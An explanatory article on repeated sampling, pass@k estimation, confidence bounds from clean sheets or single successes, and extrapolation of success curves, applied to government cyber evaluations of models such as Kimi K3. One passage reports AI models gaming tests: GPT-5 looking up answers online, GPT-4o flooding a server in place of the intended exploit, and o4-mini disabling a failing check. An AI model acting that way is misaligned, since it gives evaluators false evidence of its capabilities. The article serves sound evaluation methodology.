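# Repeated sampling and pass@k extrapolation as bounds on a model's capabilities from query access

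## What do successes and failures show about a model known only through queries?

Repeated sampling means giving an AI model the same task many times and counting how often it succeeds. Developers use it to get more correct answers from a model, and evaluators use it to learn what a model can do, including things it manages only once in a hundred tries. The method requires only query access, which is the ability to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Its users don't need to see the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or know how the developer trained it.

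That suits a foreign evaluator, a body that tests another country's model without the developer's full cooperation. The US government's AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate frontier models from China and to assess "adversary AI systems", according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the government for months.

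In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the model and a few days before it planned to release the weights. Two of the results are typical of such tests and support very different kinds of conclusion. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in one of ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). On ExploitBench, it did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, for any of the 41 real vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome.

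### Attempts, success probability and pass@k

An attempt is one complete, fresh try at a task, graded as a success or failure. For an agent, which may submit several answers during a long run, the attempt can be the whole run. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit up to 999 answers per run, and in one condition told them after each answer whether it was right. Each run counts as one attempt because its answers build on one another. They made five separate runs per task in each condition.

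The success probability, p, is the chance that one attempt at a given task succeeds under a fixed prompt, tools, token limit and grader. Pass@1 is another name for it. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and for a single task it follows from p in two steps. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The only alternative to "all fail" is "at least one succeeds", hence

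pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes three programming tasks that its model, Codex, solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The chance of at least one success is 99% with two attempts at the first task and 84% with ten at the second. A single attempt at the third will almost always fail, but a hundred attempts have a 39% chance of at least one success.

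For a test with several tasks, pass@k is calculated for each task and then averaged. The three Codex tasks have a pass@10 of practically 1, 0.84 and 0.05, which averages 0.63. Averaging the three probabilities first and putting the result, 0.36, into the formula gives 0.99, which is far too high because it treats all three tasks as equally hard. On the full test of 164 problems, Codex's score rose from 28.8% with one attempt to 70.2% with a hundred.

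Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the success among the failures. When Chen and colleagues drew a hundred programs per problem from an improved Codex, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. When they picked the one program to which the model gave the highest average probability, without running the tests, it was correct for 44.5%. This gap hardly matters for break-ins and exploits, since an attacker can usually see whether the attack worked. For a task such as designing a new material, where checking is slow or expensive, pass@k overstates what a user would get.

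The multiplication in the derivation rests on an assumption that almost all of this field shares: attempts are independent and identical. Identical means that p is the same on the first attempt and the last, so the same model, settings and grader stand behind each. Independent means that, given p, the outcome of one attempt carries no information about the next. The attempts then behave like tosses of one biased coin, and the number of successes c in n attempts follows the binomial distribution,

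P(c) = C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n − c),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things out of n. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, call this the usual premise of pass@k evaluation. An evaluator with query access can secure part of it by opening a new session each time and leaving the prompt alone. That the same model sits behind the interface on every call is something the evaluator has to take on trust, and a rival has ways to abuse that trust.

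### Why p belongs to the whole setup

The value of p depends on how the model is tested as well as on the model itself. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that, for harmful outputs, the rate an evaluator observes depends on the model, the prompting method, the scoring rule, the threat being tested for and the sampling procedure. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even though the model's weights stay the same.

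The changes can be very large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory bugs. Another team then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software around a model that supplies its tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71% of the bugs on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Treating the 5% as a property of GPT-4 Turbo itself would therefore have underestimated the model by a factor of fourteen.

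Token limits have a similar effect. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 20 million would presumably have recorded only failures, even for models that complete the attack more than half the time with 100 million.

Temperature is the setting that controls how varied a model's outputs are, and the best value depends on k. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for a hundred. A higher temperature makes answers worse on average, but a large set of them is more likely to include a good one. So an evaluator who tunes the setup for pass@1 and then uses it to report pass@100 has probably understated pass@100.

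The provider controls some of the setup, and a foreign evaluator cannot see that part. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one stores the weights at lower precision. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, asks evaluators to record the provider, the sampling settings, the reasoning effort, the state of the safeguards and the number of trials. Without such a record, a claim about a model is really a claim about a testing configuration, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities.

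The strongest US models completed "The Last Ones" in six and seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 completed it in one. UK AISI and CAISI ran the closed US models with their safeguards switched off. They did not need to do this for Kimi K3 because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably explain little of the gap. The ten attempts cannot show whether a scaffold better suited to Kimi K3 would have narrowed the gap.

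### Estimating pass@k from a record of attempts

Nobody observes p directly. An evaluator has a record of n attempts at a task, c of them successes. The crudest way to estimate pass@k is to make exactly k attempts and note whether any succeeded, but that gives a yes or a no for each task and swings a great deal from one test to the next. Chen and colleagues instead made more attempts than they needed (200 per task, for k up to 100) and used

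estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The fraction is the chance of getting no successes when k of the n outcomes are drawn at random without replacement. There are C(n, k) possible draws, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures.

If a model succeeds on two of ten attempts, we can estimate pass@5 as the fraction of five-attempt subsets that contain at least one success. Of the C(10, 5) = 252 subsets, C(8, 5) = 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 7/9, or about 0.78. We can check this another way. A random subset omits the first success with probability 5/10 and, given that, the second with probability 4/9, so it omits both with probability 2/9.

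A more obvious method is to put the observed rate, 2/10, into the earlier formula, which gives 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67. But this method is biased, because its average over all the records an evaluator might have got is too low. For example, suppose p is 0.5 and the evaluator makes two attempts, so the true pass@2 is 0.75. The record shows no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The obvious method gives 0, 0.75 and 1 for these records, a weighted average of 0.625. The card method gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages to the true value of 0.75.

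The card method is right on average for every n, k and p, as long as k is no larger than n. Any given hand of k attempts is all failures with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction is the share of hands that are all failures, so its average is also (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues prove this algebraically. They multiply the fraction by the binomial probability of each c, sum over c, and use the identity C(n − c, k) C(n, c) / C(n, k) = C(n − k, c) to factor (1 − p)^k out of the sum. The remaining sum is the total probability of a binomial distribution with n − k attempts, which is 1.

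The method works only up to k = n. With n = 10 and k = 11, the denominator C(10, 11) is zero, so the fraction has no value. No other formula avoids this limit without further assumptions. The average of any number computed from c, taken over possible records, is a weighted sum of binomial probabilities, which is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. The target (1 − p)^k has degree k, so the two cannot agree for every p when k exceeds n. Singh and Singh prove a stronger result, that testing more tasks at the same n does not in general overcome this limit either.

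The estimate is already poorly supported as k approaches n. For Kimi K3's one success in ten, it gives 0.1 for pass@1, 0.5 for pass@5 and 1 for pass@10. Yet if the true success probability is 0.1, another ten attempts would all fail 35% of the time. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues object to pass@k on roughly these grounds in *Don't Pass@k*. They argue that it ranks models unstably when there are few trials, and they prefer to estimate the underlying success probability and state the uncertainty. That seems right for ranking models, but an evaluator who worries about a rival's best result out of many tries still needs pass@k, with n well above k.

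### One success against many failures

A model can do a task if some setup exists in which it succeeds. A single verified success proves this, since an event with probability zero does not happen. Failures cannot prove the opposite. If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. This is above zero for every p below 1, so no finite run of failures rules out a small p in the setup tried, and it gives no information about setups that nobody tried. Barnett and Thiergart describe a demonstrated capability as a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much. They argue that evaluations cannot supply an upper bound, meaning that it can do no more, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether the model has given its best.

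Kaur expresses the imbalance as a ratio. If a testing procedure registers a false success with probability 1%, a reproduced success favours "the model can produce this under some procedure" over "it cannot under any" by a factor of 100. A record with no successes gives a factor close to 1, and Kaur adds that this holds for any number of attempts. Taken literally, that is too strong, because if each attempt has a fixed nonzero probability p of succeeding, a long enough run of failures becomes very unlikely. But being able to succeed under some procedure does not imply any minimum p under the procedure actually used, so the evaluator never knows how many attempts are enough.

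Successes need to be verified because a model can pass a test without doing the task. CAISI found such cases when it searched the logs of its own tests. GPT-5 looked up answers to hacking puzzles in write-ups posted online. GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server through a particular software flaw but flooded it with random data instead. When asked to fix a failing check in some code, o4-mini disabled the check. Without the log search, each of these would have counted as a success. Lucky guesses also produce false successes, since random choice on a four-option question has a p of 0.25.

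Three claims about a model often run together in discussion of such results, and the Kimi K3 tests help to pull them apart.

One verified success is enough to show that a model did a task. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for small, expensive tests because large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from one completed run that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once somebody has directed it to and given it a way in. The run itself proves slightly less, because the simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise noisy behaviour and contained a deliberate path to the goal. Whether the conclusion holds for real networks depends on how closely they resemble the simulated one.

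Failures are good evidence that a model rarely does something when asked in a particular way, because that claim is only about p under one setup. How good the evidence is depends on the number of failures. Kimi K3 scored 0 out of 41 on code execution, while the most capable models averaged 20 out of 41, and chance can hardly explain a difference that large. The score is much weaker evidence that Kimi K3's true rate is near zero, because if it had a 5% chance on each of the 41, it would still score 0 about one time in eight.

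The claim that a model cannot do a task covers every setup, including those nobody has thought of yet, so more attempts of the same kind cannot establish it. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, found that plain repeated sampling solved at most 60.6% of a set of programming problems in 200 attempts, partly because the attempts were often near-copies of one another. When they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet draft many different plans and then write code from them, it solved 77.0% in 200 attempts.

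Barnett and Thiergart accept one weaker version of "cannot" in principle. If the evaluators are better than any likely attacker at drawing out a model's abilities, their failure is a reason to think that attackers will fail too. This reasoning is a poor fit for a rival state, whose developer holds the weights, can train the model further for the task, and may have tools that no outsider has seen. Even a developer's own evaluation is only a lower bound, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), since others may later get more out of the model than the developer did. A foreign evaluator working through a public interface has fewer means than either the developer or those others.

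## How tight a bound do repeated failures or a single success give?

Failures cannot prove inability, but they do limit how often a model can succeed in a given setup. A clean sheet, a record of n attempts with no success in it, has probability (1 − p)^n. For a large p this is tiny, so the evaluator can rule out every p that makes it smaller than some agreed level, usually 5%. The largest p that remains is the solution of

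(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms turns the equation into n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n. After 300 attempts with no success, the exact limit is 0.99% and the approximation is 1%. After ten, the exact limit is 26% and the approximation is 30%.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in 1983, in an article called "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) revisit one of that article's examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. A contrast agent that radiologists have used for years causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent causes none in its first 167 patients. The upper limit on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve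 times the known risk of the old agent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) restated the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for surgeons and anyone else who reads of an operation with no complications so far.

Chang (2026) proves in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* that an evaluator who uses a 95% confidence level and declares p to be below some value after enough straight failures is wrong at most 5% of the time, however far above that value the true p lies. This does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below the limit, a claim that would require a prior belief about p. For 99% confidence, the evaluator replaces the 3 with 4.6.

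Kaur calculates how often an AI model that sometimes gives harmful answers would, by chance, give none in a safety test. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time would almost never give 520 harmless answers in a row, but one with a 0.1% rate would do so in 59% of tests. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 299 attempts for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%.

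The calculation also works for different tasks tried once each, but then it bounds only their average success probability. If we count each of the 41 Chrome vulnerabilities as one attempt, Kimi K3's score of zero on code execution gives an upper bound of 7% on its average. For any particular vulnerability, the single failure gives an upper bound of 95%.

### One success in 300 attempts

When some attempts succeed, the standard confidence limits on the success probability p are those that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to samples from a language model. For c successes in n attempts, the lower limit is the value of p at which the probability of c or more successes is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the value at which the probability of c or fewer successes is 2.5%. Together they give a 95%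 interval.

For one success in 300, the equations are

lower limit: 1 − (1 − p)^300 = 0.025, so p = 0.0084%

upper limit: (1 − p)^300 + 300p(1 − p)^299 = 0.025, so p = 1.84%.

The observed rate is 0.33%, so the true rate could be about five times higher or forty times lower. The lower limit is so low because a model with a very small p will sometimes succeed early. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten runs, which gives limits of 0.25% and 44.5%.

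An evaluator who cares only about the upper limit can assign the whole 5% to that side. The upper limit after one success is then about 4.7/n, or 1.57% for 300 attempts, compared with 0.99% after no successes. The success raises the upper limit by a little more than half, but it matters more for the lower limit, because that limit is exactly zero when every attempt fails.

The textbook formula based on the normal distribution is unsuitable for such records. With one success in 300 it gives a range from −0.3% to 1.0%, and with none it gives an interval of zero width, as if the evaluator knew that p was zero. Hariri and colleagues warn against it for the same reasons.

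The strength of the evidence from a single success also depends heavily on the grader's accuracy. If the grader wrongly passes 1 in 300 failed attempts, a model with no ability at all would have a 63% chance of at least one recorded success in 300 attempts. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit would then reflect only the grader's mistakes.

Kaur compares how much zero harmful outputs and one harmful output should move an evaluator who is undecided between a rate p and half that rate. With 520 attempts and p = 1%, zero harmful outputs favour the lower rate by a factor of 14. One harmful output also favours the lower rate, by a factor of 7, because the evaluator would expect about five at a rate of 1%. With p = 0.1%, zero harmful outputs favour the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, while one favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.5. One harmful output is therefore more informative than zero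 only when harmful outputs are rare for the number of attempts.

### Bayesian limits and the choice of prior

A Bayesian evaluator starts from a prior, a distribution expressing their beliefs about p before the test. The usual choice is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), where a and b act roughly like counts of earlier successes and failures. After c successes in n attempts, the distribution becomes Beta(a + c, b + n − c), and the evaluator finds the range that contains 95% of the probability.

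Hariri and colleagues recommend the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which makes every value of p equally likely before sampling. For one success in 300, it gives an interval from 0.08% to 1.84%. The upper end is almost the same as Clopper and Pearson's, but the lower end is almost ten times higher because the uniform prior gives very little weight to tiny values of p.

The prior matters most when there are no successes. After n failures, the uniform prior gives an upper limit of about 3/(n + 1), which is the rule of three with one extra failure. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is also standard and gives about 1.9/n. After ten failures, the two limits are 24% and 17%. Winkler and colleagues show that symmetric priors with still smaller parameters can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero, though each of these priors is reputed to be neutral. All of them also put half of their probability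 on values of p above 0.5, which is implausible for a hard task.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that the evaluator should base the prior on real knowledge. In their contrast agent example, they choose a prior with an average of 0.15%, the risk of the old agent, and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. This lowers the upper limit after 167 patients from 1.8% to 0.11%. Nearly all of this reduction comes from assuming that the new agent resembles the old one.

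Hariri and colleagues suggest using results from an older version of a model in a similar way. This is sensible for ranking models, where a bad prior makes the results somewhat less accurate, but risky for setting an upper limit on what a rival's new model can do. The evaluator is testing the new model because it may have gained an ability that the old one lacked.

A cautious upper limit can also mislead when it is used as an estimate. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the upper limit of 3/13,000 as the test's false-alarm rate gives a 1.8% chance that the child is ill, whereas their own best estimate of the rate gives 5.3%. An evaluator would make the same mistake by using the upper limit for last year's model as a baseline, because the inflated baseline would understate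 this year's progress.

### What a clean sheet means for a user with K attempts

A user can also try many times, so the more useful quantity is pass@K, where K is the number of attempts the user makes. It rises with p, so its upper limit comes from putting the largest remaining p into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^K. Since that p satisfies 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n), the 95% upper limit is

pass@K ≤ 1 − 0.05^(K/n).

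Only the ratio of K to n matters.

| User's attempts, K | Example with n = 300 clean attempts | 95% upper limit on pass@K |
|---|---|---|
| n | 300 | 95% |
| n/2 | 150 | 78% |
| n/10 | 30 | 26% |
| n/58 | about 5 | 5% |
| n/298 | 1 | 1% |

A record of only failures is thus almost worthless as an upper bound on what somebody with the same number of attempts could do. In the first row, the evaluator's record cannot rule out any chance of success below 95% for such a user, though the true chance may well be zero.

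To find how many clean attempts a claim requires, set the limit equal to an acceptable risk r and solve for n:

n = K × ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r).

For r = 5% this is about 58 × K, and for r = 1% about 298 × K. If the user has 100 attempts, the evaluator needs 5,841 clean attempts to limit the risk to 5%, and 29,808 to limit it to 1%. One attempt at a task like "The Last Ones" may take 100 million tokens, so limiting the risk from a user with ten attempts to 5% would take up to 58 billion tokens.

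In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) prove a minimum number of failures that an evaluator must collect before certifying that a campaign of attempts will probably not succeed. The minimum holds for every valid procedure, including those that choose the next test based on earlier results. For a task with a single step, it is the same 58K or 298K. An evaluator who sees only successes and failures can reduce it only by splitting the task into steps and testing those separately.

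A single success leaves pass@K just as uncertain as repeated failures do. With one success in 300 samples, the Clopper-Pearson limits on p give a pass@100 between 0.8% and 84%.

All these figures assume a user who repeats the evaluator's kind of attempt. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* and exclude methods that use the results of one attempt to improve the next, such as repairing code after seeing its error messages. The limit still covers a user who adapts if no history of earlier attempts raises the next attempt's chance of success above the evaluator's p. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and note that it cannot be checked with the test itself.

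### The same problem in software reliability

Engineers met this limit decades ago with aircraft and reactor software, where the rare event was a malfunction. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, treat a program as a black box that malfunctions on each input with probability p. The formula for pass@n then gives the chance of at least one malfunction in n inputs. They consider a requirement that the probability of a malfunction during a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. A system that just met it would average about ten billion hours between malfunctions, so waiting for one would take over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000.

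Butler and Finelli also consider whether a fitted curve could replace the testing. They take a program that malfunctioned less often as its developers removed six bugs, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the malfunction rate, and extend it. The line reaches the required rate after 23 bugs are removed. But finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of tests, and no feasible experiment could check whether the line holds that far.

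*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar result by Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts with a particular prior representing complete ignorance, and a program then runs for a time t without failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another t without failure. So an observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first see the program run for a billion hours without failure.

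With a uniform prior, the chance of at least one success in the next K attempts after n failures is K/(n + K + 1). This is about 50% when K equals n, and it falls to 5% when n is about 19K. With the Jeffreys prior, the figures are 29% and 9K. These figures are lower than the 95% and 58K above because they average over all values of p, weighted by belief, while the confidence limit uses the largest p that the failures don't rule out. The confidence limit seems the better choice for a claim that a hostile reader will examine, because it doesn't depend on a prior that the reader could dispute.

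An evaluator can run attempts in parallel to save time, but that does not reduce the number needed. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini observe that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, and that the main doubt had then moved to the test equipment and the program that judges the output. The same doubt applies to graders of AI models. If the grader recognises only half of the real successes, the test bounds p/2, so the upper bound on p is about 6/n. If the grader always misses a certain kind of success, more attempts will not reveal it.

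### Stopping when the result looks good

The limits so far assume that the evaluator fixed n in advance. In practice, evaluators see the results as they come in, and many will be tempted to stop at a convenient moment.

Suppose the true p is exactly 1% and the evaluator wants to report that it is below 1%. A run of 299 attempts with no successes would justify the report, and this happens by luck 5% of the time. If there is a success, the evaluator might continue to 473 attempts, where a total of one success would also bring the upper limit down to 1%. If there are two, the evaluator might continue to 628, where a total of two would be low enough. Each limit is correct for its own n, but the chance of a false report rises to 7.6% with the second look and 9.3% with the third. An evaluator who keeps sampling indefinitely is certain to get the desired result eventually. Starting again after each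 success is even worse, since five new runs of 299 attempts have a 23% chance of including at least one with no successes.

Repeatedly checking a record does no harm, however, as long as it contains no successes. A record with no successes after 500 attempts also had none after 300, so the extra checks add no chances to certify by luck. *CITE* (2026), a paper on deciding when to stop sampling a model's answers, uses this fact to prove a limit that holds at all times simultaneously. Repeated checks become a problem when the evaluator is willing to certify after a success. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that the error rate of their own rule must be recalculated if the evaluator picks the number of attempts or the pass mark after seeing results, or accepts records that contain successes.

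The general remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each n, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true p. The evaluator can then stop at any time and for any reason. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction in which each n gets a share of the permitted error. With a total of δ, the share at attempt n is 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. The interval at n is the observed rate plus or minus

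√( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) ),

where δₙ is that attempt's share.

This freedom makes the upper limit much looser when successes are rare. After 300 failed attempts, the construction gives a limit of 16%. A tighter version in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 10%, and the ordinary limit is 1%. Both constructions allow for as much random variation as at p = 0.5, so they suit benchmark scores better than rare events. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses confidence sequences for benchmarks, where an evaluator wants to stop once the average score is precise enough.

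When successes are rare, planning a few looks at the results and dividing the 5% error probability between them takes fewer attempts. With three looks, each gets 1.67%, and the number of failures in a row needed to show that p is below 1% rises from 299 to 408.

For Bayesians, by contrast, the reason for stopping is irrelevant. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) appeals to the stopping rule principle, that a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the prior and the data. The principle is correct, but it does not control the error rate for a particular model. If p is exactly 1%, the evaluator who keeps sampling will eventually also be able to state a 95% Bayesian probability that p is below 1%. *Knowing When to Stop* adds that the method can fail if the model changes during the test or if earlier answers influence the choice of questions.

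### Testing many tasks at once

A similar problem arises when an evaluator tests many tasks and reports the ones with no successes. Suppose there are 20 tasks, each with a true p of 1% and 299 attempts. The chance that at least one has no successes by luck, and is falsely reported as having p below 1%, is 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%. The usual correction is to divide the 5% error rate by the number of tasks. Each of the 20 tasks then needs 597 attempts without a success. With 100 tasks, each needs 757, so the attempts needed per task rise slowly as tasks are added.

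An evaluator who makes a claim only if every attempt at every task fails needs no such correction. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a rule of this kind, which multiplies together each task's probability of producing no successes. With n failed attempts at each task, the rule limits the sum of the tasks' success probabilities to about 3/n. If ten tasks each have 300 failed attempts, the sum is at most 1%. Adding up ten separate limits would give 10%, which is far too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes more generally that combining several rule-of-three limits gives a more pessimistic result than the rule's stated 5% error rate implies.

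When an attempt can end in many different ways, the evaluator may want an upper limit on the probability of every outcome that has not yet appeared, including outcomes nobody listed. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) treats this problem in general. The limit u in *CITE* solves (1 − u)^n = 0.05u. For 300 attempts it is 2.2%, about twice the limit for one outcome named in advance.

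Pooling tasks also makes the attempts less independent. Kaur points out that test prompts are often built in families from one template, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. The standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts count as about 290 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

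Kaur's example of what can go wrong is the published report on Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, which lists four harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five answers sampled per prompt. The 95% interval for the rate of harmful cases per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive single answers, and the report does not include how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Without that number, an outsider cannot calculate the risk per answer or use it to predict the results of repeated attempts.

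## Why does success rise with more attempts, and how is the rise extrapolated?

An evaluator who has made 100 attempts at every task in a test may want to know what a user with 1,000 attempts would achieve. Counting successes is not enough, because pass@k has an unbiased estimate only when k is no larger than the number of attempts made, a limit that *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) traces to a theorem Kolmogorov published in 1950. The evaluator has to extrapolate, which means predicting pass@k for more attempts per task than were made. Most of the curves now used for extrapolation go back to a 2024 experiment.

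In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave two of Meta's Llama 3 models 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in four sets: school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), formal proofs in the language Lean (MiniF2F-MATH) and competitive programming (CodeContests). A fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, consists of real issues from software projects. Each attempt at an issue is a whole session with tools, so they stopped at 250 attempts per issue to save money.

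Success rose in all five. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best system of the time with one attempt. The success rate of the small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and that of the tiny Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH.

Some of that last gain may be luck, since answers in MATH are often short numbers that a model can guess by chance. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which Llama 3 8B reached the right answer on GSM8K, and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. But Llama 3 8B is much stronger than the Pythia models and GSM8K is easier than MATH, so that finding may not apply to Pythia's gain on MATH. On CodeContests, where guessing is harder, every Pythia model still scored zero after 10,000 attempts.

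Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula fits most of the curves:

pass@k ≈ exp(−A k^(−b)),

where A and b are positive numbers fitted separately for each model and test. A curve through the first and last SWE-bench scores has A = 1.84 and b = 0.21. It gives 27% for five attempts, and the measured figure was 29.6%. The fit is poorer elsewhere, most visibly for Llama 3 8B on the Lean proofs. Models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways on a logarithmic scale. A weaker member of a family thus behaves roughly like a stronger one that gets a fixed fraction of the attempts.

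Current frontier models show the same rise on professional work. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models complete 45 audit documents eight times each. Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate rose from 69% with one attempt to 87% with eight. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both passed about 44% of the time with one attempt, but with eight, Sol reached 64% and Astra 76%. If all 45 documents had been equally hard, both models would have reached 99%.

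Model rankings can therefore depend on k. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) awards points for answers to questions about laboratory protocols. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol were statistically tied on one attempt, but Kimi K3 was clearly ahead when only the best of ten answers counted.

### Exponential on each task, a power law on average

On a single task, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, shrinking by the same factor with each additional attempt. Brown and colleagues' formula seems to conflict with this, because under a power law failure shrinks by the same factor only each time the number of attempts is multiplied, say by ten. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reexamined the Pythia results on MATH and found that failure fell exponentially on each problem, while the average over the 128 problems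 fell as a power law.

The difficulty distribution, which is how the tasks' success probabilities are spread between 0 and 1, explains this. Suppose half of the tasks have a 10% chance of success per attempt, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on, with each group half as large and ten times as hard as the last. The average failure rate is then 65% after 10 attempts, 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. The model has solved almost all of the first group after 100 attempts and almost all of the second after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts solves roughly one more group, which leaves about half as many tasks unsolved.

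The general result needs only the share of tasks with very small p. Suppose that the share with p below x is about C x^a when x is small, for some positive C and a. The density of tasks at p is the derivative of this share, C a p^(a − 1). The failure curve R(k), which is 1 minus pass@k, is the average of (1 − p)^k over all tasks. For large k, only tasks with small p contribute to it, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Hence

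R(k) ≈ C a ∫ e^(−kp) p^(a − 1) dp, with p running from 0 to infinity.

Extending the range beyond p = 1 adds almost nothing, because e^(−kp) is tiny there. Now substitute u = kp, which takes k out of the integral:

R(k) ≈ C a k^(−a) ∫ e^(−u) u^(a − 1) du = C a Γ(a) k^(−a) = C Γ(a + 1) k^(−a).

The integral over u defines the gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to fractions and satisfies a Γ(a) = Γ(a + 1).

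After k attempts, a model has probably solved the tasks with p well above 1/k but not those with p well below it. The failure rate is therefore close to the share of tasks with p below 1/k, which is C k^(−a). The factor Γ(a + 1) corrects for the lack of a sharp cutoff at 1/k, and for a between 0 and 1 it changes the result by at most 12%. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, then C and a are both 1 and the formula gives 1/k, while the exact answer is 1/(k + 1).

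Brown and colleagues' formula has the same form for large k, because the negative logarithm of pass@k is close to R(k) once failure is rare. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: if failure keeps following a power law as k grows, the difficulty distribution must have this shape near zero. They use this result to explain why Llama 3 8B's failure curve fell faster than any power law in a test with harmful requests. Every request had succeeded at least once within the budget, so no group of nearly impossible tasks slowed the fall in the average failure rate. Tasks with a p of exactly zero instead make the curve flatten.

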